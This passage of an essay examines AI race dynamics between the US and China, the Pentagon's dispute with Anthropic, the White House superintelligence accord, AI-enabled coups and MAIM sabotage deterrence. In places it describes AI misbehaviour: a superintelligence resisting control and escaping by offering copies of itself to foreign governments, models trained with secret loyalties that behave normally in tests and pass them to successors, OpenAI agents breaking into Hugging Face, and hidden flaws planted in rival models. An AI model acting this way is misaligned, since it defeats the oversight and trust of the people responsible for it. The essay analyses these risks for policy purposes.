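Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote, traces the history of American fears about Chinese AI. They took hold in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data and warned them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would put the country behind its Chinese competitors. The investor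 Marc Andreessen later wrote an essay opposing safety regulation, in which he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

These people stood to gain from lighter regulation or government contracts, and the Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Rendall and colleagues compare them to groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information, benefited from competition and exaggerated the foreign threat. Their interests are a good reason to check their claims against evidence about China, but a company can also profit from a warning that is true.

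China is competing in AI. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Some Chinese companies have larger aims, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. But a company's ambition is weaker evidence of national aims than a government programme would be, and the government's 2017 plan was about leading in AI generally.

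Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also do not think China is obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They doubt that even the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed some exports of advanced chips to China. A government could hide its intentions, so the public record makes a Chinese race to superintelligence less likely but does not rule it out.

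The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) interprets the evidence differently. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be largely right. Companies competing for customers might push AI towards superintelligence even if the Chinese government had no plan to get there first, and that race could still weaken safety standards. But if Beijing has no such plan, an American programme designed to beat it would be a response to a nonexistent threat.

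*Against Aschenbrenner* contends that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner fears more likely. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China may feel forced to race if this view takes hold in the United States. In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. Public statements could encourage that belief in both countries, since Chinese officials can read American calls for "global dominance" and Americans can read China's 2017 plan.

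### Could there be nothing to win?

Some critics think superintelligence is not an asset for states to compete over, because no state could control it. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion contrasts nuclear weapons, which remain tools that people use, with superintelligent systems, which would pursue their own objectives and could overpower a country's security institutions. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

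Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence determined to resist with small children trying to control an adult. The system might also exploit the rivalry between states. They cite the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it could send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted a copy as a weapon might therefore be helping the system escape.

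Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, came close to this view in November 2026. In an essay quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he also criticised the "lazy thinking" that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is building it safely.

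His essay does not go as far as Aguirre's argument. It concerns unconstrained self-improvement and an extreme gap in ability, and he believes people could have more power over their lives if the whole industry changes course. He also wrote as an executive of a company that is trying to build such systems. Still, his position is very different from telling a president to win the AI war.

How much a state gains by building superintelligence first depends on its enmity toward its rival and on the chance that the winner keeps control. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state scores 0.8 on the enmity scale and that whichever country wins has a 50% chance of keeping control. Coming first is then worth 0.5 to the state and coming second is worth 0.1, so it has a lot to gain by winning. If the chance of keeping control is only 10%, coming first is worth 0.1 and coming second 0.02. If the chance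 is zero, both are worth nothing, and it makes no difference who wins, however much the rivals hate each other.

A state should then care much more about preventing superintelligence than about building it first. If it valued a world without superintelligence at 0.3, it would prefer that world to winning the race whenever its chance of keeping control was below 30%. The ability to stop a project, including its own, would be a more valuable asset than a lead.

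However, nobody has proved that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. The comparisons with children and adults assume that the system would try to resist control, and researchers still disagree about how likely that is. A government that expected its engineers to succeed could accept all of Aguirre's claims about an uncontrolled superintelligence and still think it could gain from building one.

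States can also gain from AI that is far less capable than superintelligence. A system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks is useful, and even a slight improvement makes it more so. Each improvement may look safe enough because people managed to control the previous system. If there is a point beyond which nobody could stay in control, a state that improves its systems in small steps may not recognise it in time.

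## Who inside a state would hold the control?

When a state controls an AI system, particular people give the orders, and they could use the system against fellow citizens as well as foreigners. They might be elected leaders, generals, party officials or executives of the company that built it. In the United States, the government and one of its AI suppliers spent most of 2026 fighting over which of them could set limits on military use. The Chinese government has more ways to make its companies obey, so a similar fight there would probably never reach a court.

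### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the history, most of which neither side disputes. In July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision. The bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

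In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

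The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

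Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the defence department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

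### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March.

| Law | Whose actions can create a supply chain risk | Ruling | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | An "adversary" | A California district court struck down the designation on 27 August | Blocked by a permanent injunction |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | "Any person" | The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation on 25 September | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

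In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivering it, and the government then argued that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. But the department tests every new model before using it, and its records contained no explanation of why those tests would miss sabotage. Lin also cited reports that the National Security Agency had begun using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, in April, which was hard to reconcile with the government's claim that the company was a potential saboteur. Her ruling left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

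The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against having a court manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. In September they ruled 2–1 for the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority did not think the 2018 law required any bad motive, though the dissenting judge did.

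According to Steptoe, two incidents helped persuade the majority. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that Claude would not answer some of their questions, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Lin gave both incidents less weight. The researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had also told it that the company did not object to its tools being used in the operation.

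Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also thought Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company could not touch a model after delivery. This is a reasonable concern, because a developer's earlier choices can affect which orders a model will follow even when a department possesses the model and keeps the developer out. But it applies to every developer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model.

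The two disputed bans were not part of the model's training. Another judge, Gregory Katsas, asked why Anthropic could not build its ban on autonomous warfare into Claude. The company's lawyer said this was not currently possible, according to Courthouse News.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, and by September 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from the company (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses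 viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### Should a company be able to say no?

The government's main argument is that citizens can vote out a president but not a company's chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that after the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief, not a technology company. Amodei accepted part of this, saying publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

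In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects on practical grounds to a supplier of vital technology reserving control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure how they will be able to use it. If ten suppliers each wrote their own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation might have to consult all ten.

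Developers can reply that they know better than their customers where their models fail. A manufacturer that thinks its helicopter is unsafe in a storm should say so, and may reasonably decline to sell it for flying in storms. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where the worry is partly that Claude would be too effective.

For surveillance, the developers' better argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date. The executive is also usually the first to decide what the law allows, and may do so in secret. A company that refuses gives the public a chance to learn of a dispute before the surveillance begins. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A group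 of former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, has supported the request.

OpenAI's position makes the dispute harder to interpret. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons systems. If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it punished another company for requesting. The details may differ, such as who decides whether a use breaks the rules. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

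A supplier's refusal does little to protect citizens if the government can find a replacement within months. It also leaves an important public question to executives nobody elected, who might give way under a different owner or for a president they liked. Congress could settle the question better by writing the limits into law, which would bind the department whichever company it used. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

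### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, Amodei joined the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised to:

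- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not set up a common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore hire an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise.

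The companies did agree on some dates when they met officials on 3 December. They would hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The four commitments are mostly about whether models behave as their developers intend, and they do not limit the goals a developer or government may pursue. A model that faithfully helped its owner gain power over everyone else could in principle pass every audit.

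On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The name follows an executive order of 29 September that told the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, so the term covers AI in general, not just systems far more capable than people. An appointment alone gives an official no new legal power over companies, so Clayton's influence will depend on existing law and on how much the companies want to please the president.

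Companies' owners also influence the government. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend how the United States should keep its military advantage. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed the accord the day before, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that in November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records, but the case is unresolved. If the same people sell AI to the state and advise it on what to buy, it is hard to tell whether the state is directing the companies or they are directing it.

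### State direction in China

The Chinese state can direct its AI companies through law, ownership and the Communist Party. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Companies must let party members set up branches inside them. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator before offering generative AI that could influence public opinion. State-backed investors have bought 1% stakes, often called "golden shares", in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The ByteDance stake came with the right to appoint a director, which gives the state far more influence than a 1% stake normally would.

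Companies also know what can happen if they annoy the authorities. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities halted his payments company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history.

The American government can also be heavy-handed, as its treatment of Anthropic shows. The main difference from China is how a company can respond. Anthropic argued its case in public, sued the defence secretary and won in one of two courts. A Chinese company that refused the army would have little hope of doing the same, and would probably give way before anyone outside heard about the disagreement.

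The Chinese Communist Party can have power over companies without directing their research in detail. In 2017 the government picked companies to lead in particular fields, such as Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging, but relied on their engineers to decide how to build the systems. Officials who can dismiss a chief executive may not be able to tell whether a model will follow orders, or whose orders it will follow.

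### Taking power without followers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Anyone attempting this today needs many other people to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but some commanders would not attack the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that reliably obeyed the group would remove much of the need for human cooperation.

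The simplest danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose a president replaces much of the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the head of government. Each replacement might seem a sensible way to save money or keep up with a rival. But if the president later cancelled an election, there might be few people left who could refuse an order.

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty. A company's chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, might train a model to behave normally in tests but serve their interests when an opportunity arises. If the company then used that model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. The army might buy these systems without knowing about the loyalty and discover it too late.

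Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan a takeover, break into computer networks or design weapons while everyone else relied on much weaker systems. A rapid intelligence explosion would widen the gap.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest several safeguards. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup and put the same rule in their contracts with governments. Independent groups should test whether the models follow this rule. Auditors should look for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and the code used to train them, and strong security should stop insiders from adding any. Developers should also share their capabilities with several independent institutions. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

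Some of these safeguards exist in a weak form. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, although it does not require them to look for secret loyalties. The Pentagon uses several AI suppliers. But the September ruling makes it riskier for a company to insist on limits in a government contract, and such limits are among the protections the researchers want.

Other safeguards could be difficult to put into practice. A model trained to refuse illegal orders would have to identify which orders were illegal, perhaps while two people both claimed to be president. A government with the model's weights might train the refusals out. Sharing capabilities more widely would reduce a small group's advantage but would also give foreign spies more places to steal them from.

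No AI system in 2026 could replace an army, so a coup of this kind is not an immediate danger. It would become more plausible as AI became both more capable and more obedient. Making AI more obedient can therefore reduce the risk of misalignment while increasing the risk of misuse within a country. Katzke and Futerman count such a coup among the reasons not to race.

### Who gains from a national victory?

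A country's own rulers, like a foreign conqueror, would have less reason to look after people whose taxes, work and military service they no longer needed. Countries that live on oil revenue may be the closest comparison. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian rule, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The effects of an AI victory might similarly depend on how well a country's institutions could already restrain its rulers.

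This affects how much risk a citizen should accept in a race. Suppose she values a victory that leaves her government answerable to voters at 1, a victory that frees her rulers from them at 0.3, rival control at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. All of these figures are invented. If the rival would otherwise win and keep control of its AI, the largest risk of disaster she should accept for a 10% chance of winning is:

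| Chance that victory frees her rulers | Value of victory to her | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5% |

Her rulers might value victory at 1 in every row, so they would accept a 40% risk throughout. They could sincerely describe the race as a national interest even if most of the nation would be better off without it.

In this example, she still prefers a dictator of her own nationality to a foreign one. Losing the race would not protect her from a home-grown dictator, since a leader can also abuse second-best AI. Her best option might be to support the national effort only if the safeguards came first, because she would have little power to demand them after a victory, when her government no longer needed her taxes, work or vote.

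## Would a state sabotage a rival's AI project?

A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it feared that the project would succeed or that the rival would lose control of the AI. Spying and covert interference are the most likely methods, since intelligence agencies already use both. Open attacks on data centres are much less likely between nuclear powers and might only delay the project.

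### How the threat would work

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the project would endanger other states whether the rival gained a decisive advantage from it or lost control of it. Those states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project early, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start.

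Two very different states could therefore reach the same decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that each values a world without superintelligence at 0.5 and thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the rival. One has an enmity of 0.8 and is sure the rival will keep control. The other has no enmity toward the rival but gives it only a 20% chance of keeping control. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 to either state, and sabotage is worth 0.35 if it does not start a war. If war would be as bad as an AI disaster, both should accept a risk of war of up to about 43%. For a state with an enmity of only 0.2 and a rival that had a 90% chance of keeping control, doing nothing would be worth 0.72, and sabotage would make things worse.

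The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage that sets back the training of a model, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would go only as far as it needed to. Each step would show the rival how seriously the state took the matter and give the rival a chance to back down.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens action before the rival finishes its project. The state making the threat does not have to admit responsibility for sabotage, because the prospect of it may be enough to deter the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja explain this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published on 22 September 2025 in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.

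Hendrycks and Khoja do not think threats alone would keep the peace. They want states to:

- agree on the steps of the ladder, so that neither side mistakes a warning for the start of a war;
- tie their threats to particular dangers and keep discussing where the limits lie;
- avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation;
- let others check what they are doing, for example by verifying where chips are and allowing AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

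They expect this arrangement to last for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will behave this way and recommend that they do, though someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is terrible. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article promoting the idea, both expects MAIM to become "the default regime" and urges the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

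Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. For the prediction, Delaney uses the example of China trying to stop the United States and gives rough odds for three claims. Each estimate assumes the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
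| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as predicted. The same figures, which are one researcher's judgement, imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage, and a 17% chance that such sabotage happens and the United States refuses to back down. On these estimates, sabotage is considerably more likely than successful deterrence. Delaney adds that Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

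Whether states *should* adopt MAIM depends on other factors, and Delaney names three: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely a slowdown is to give researchers time to solve alignment, and how a future shared with China compares in value with one that America dominates. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept some risk of escalation to get one, while someone who expects sabotage to end in nuclear war would prefer almost any alternative.

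These views also lead to opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM might put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. A supporter of racing might put them underground and threaten severe retaliation against anyone who struck them. Delaney thinks both should want more alignment research and better ways to verify an agreement.

### Would anyone know when to act?

David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website that gives his own views. Three concern the line a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, others must be able to see when it crosses, and both sides must know where the line is. The other four are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to act, that the harm it threatens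 outweighs what the rival would gain by crossing, and that the rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without people. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because systems that write ordinary software could soon be designing their own successors, leaving other states little time to respond. A rival could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

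An earlier line would also be hard to draw. Training a model to program well probably also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the developer intends this. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after the main training is over. Foreign governments know even less. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites two surprises, the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

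Abecassis also finds the proposal's argument circular. Under the proposal, states would win inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would be long enough to interfere. They also deny that the line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. If other communication failed, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

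The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Somebody who attacks a power grid knows it is an attack, even if they are unsure how much damage the victim will tolerate. A company that improves its research tools every month may not realise it is close to a line, and its government may not know what the company is doing. Abecassis would rather draw lines around chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily. States would then also have to give up or delay some harmless uses of AI.

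### Would sabotage stop the project?

A government that starts a nuclear war can be almost certain of devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that sabotage is not as certain to stop a rival's AI project, because the rival could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its training elsewhere, spread the work across many sites or put it underground.

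Past experience partly supports these doubts. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. He also reports that players representing the United States and China in exercises commonly sabotage each other's AI projects. This slows both projects, but he has not yet seen it stop either. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players may behave differently from governments.

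Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raise a different problem, which is that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. The state might as well carry on and hope the project survives.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier to disrupt than this suggests. The leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to bury. Security at most AI companies is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival could protect itself against all this, but it would have to divert time and money from its AI research.

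They also say that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. If states reserved their worst threats for intelligence recursion, the rival might choose a slower and less dangerous method. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would at least learn how hostile its intentions were.

A delay could deter a state that mainly wants to be first. If the American lead is only two to three months, as Asia Society estimates, losing six months would put the United States behind. That prospect would also give China a reason to sabotage American projects and try to win the race with its own. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China did this, but thinks it would be more willing to slow down if China also limited its own AI.

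In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft might reassure a state that fears being left behind, but it would not reassure one that fears loss of control, since two governments would then have a system that neither might be able to direct.

### Could it start a war?

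Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, think MAIM would make war more likely. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify a war. Each side would be close to paranoid about the other, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

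Even a low step on the escalation ladder, such as a cyberattack, could be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests how a state could wrongly blame a rival government for sabotage. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a leading Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have spent those four days suspecting the American government, and an apology from an American company might not have changed its mind.

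Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Without it, frightened states might still attack on poor evidence. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer an all-out preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Agreed steps and inspections would make such attacks less likely. They also reject Rehman's description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the phrase better describes a state that seeks total dominance, and that sabotaging such a state's project would be self-defence.

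Critics cannot blame MAIM for every danger of a race, but a doctrine can add new ones. A government that has promised to act at a certain point may feel obliged to do so even on weak evidence, to keep its next threat credible. The rival may also call its project self-defence and treat the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

Under what Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and protect society and AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient. This directly opposes MAIM, whose supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to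 strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM would rest on the constant threat of attacking first.

His plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and at different times in different fields. If AI research suddenly accelerated, a government that had promised not to interfere would be under great pressure to break its word.

### Do states attack their rivals' programmes?

States have attacked their rivals' nuclear programmes before. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort against Iran. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China in the early 1960s may be a closer comparison. American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme before its first test and decided against it, even though China was far weaker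 then than it is now.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might push states into a preventive attack over AGI. In another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they consider three scenarios and judge that war is unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. In MAIM the typical attacker is a country that is falling behind, but on their view other countries should worry at least as much about the one that develops AGI first.

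The danger also depends on what leaders believe. According to the paper, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead. Advocates of MAIM are trying to convince governments of much the same. If they convince them but fail to get the inspections and agreed limits, they could make an attack more likely.

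Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss Burdette and Demelash's work, but they answer a related objection, that governments regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. They expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument is a fair reason not to rule out preventive attacks, but weaker evidence that governments will change their minds in time, or that they will settle on MAIM when they do.

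### Has any government adopted it?

No government appears to have adopted MAIM by late 2026, and there is no public case of a state sabotaging a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence. To adopt it, a government would have to tell its rivals which projects it would not tolerate and what it might do about them. Spying on AI companies does not meet that standard, because governments spy on rivals' industries for many reasons.

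Early in 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that either the United States or China was thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Chinese experts, according to most of the reports he had seen, regarded the competition as gradual and did not expect a sudden strategic defeat. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins" also fits a race better than a policy of mutual vulnerability. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI.

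Successful covert sabotage might never become public, and a company whose training run failed might blame an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect military hackers to routinely prepare attacks on rivals' data centres, without waiting for a new doctrine. The lack of public threats still matters, because a state cannot deter anyone with a threat it keeps secret.

Abecassis asked in 2025 why states had not already gone beyond restricting exports to threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects. They may not believe superintelligence is close. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to it. A country only months behind may also expect to catch up, and so have little reason to risk a war.

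### What if sabotage makes the rival's AI less safe?

Sabotage could leave a rival with a system that is still powerful but harder to control. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden flaws into American models, or claim to have done so, so that the United States would not trust those models with military work. If the Americans found a flaw or believed the claim, they might decide not to use the model. If they missed a real flaw, they might deploy a model that behaved in ways neither country intended.

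Falsely claiming that a rival's models contain a planted flaw might be safer than planting one. The rival would have to search its models carefully, and could find problems it had caused itself. But if several such searches found nothing, the rival might start ignoring these claims, including true ones.

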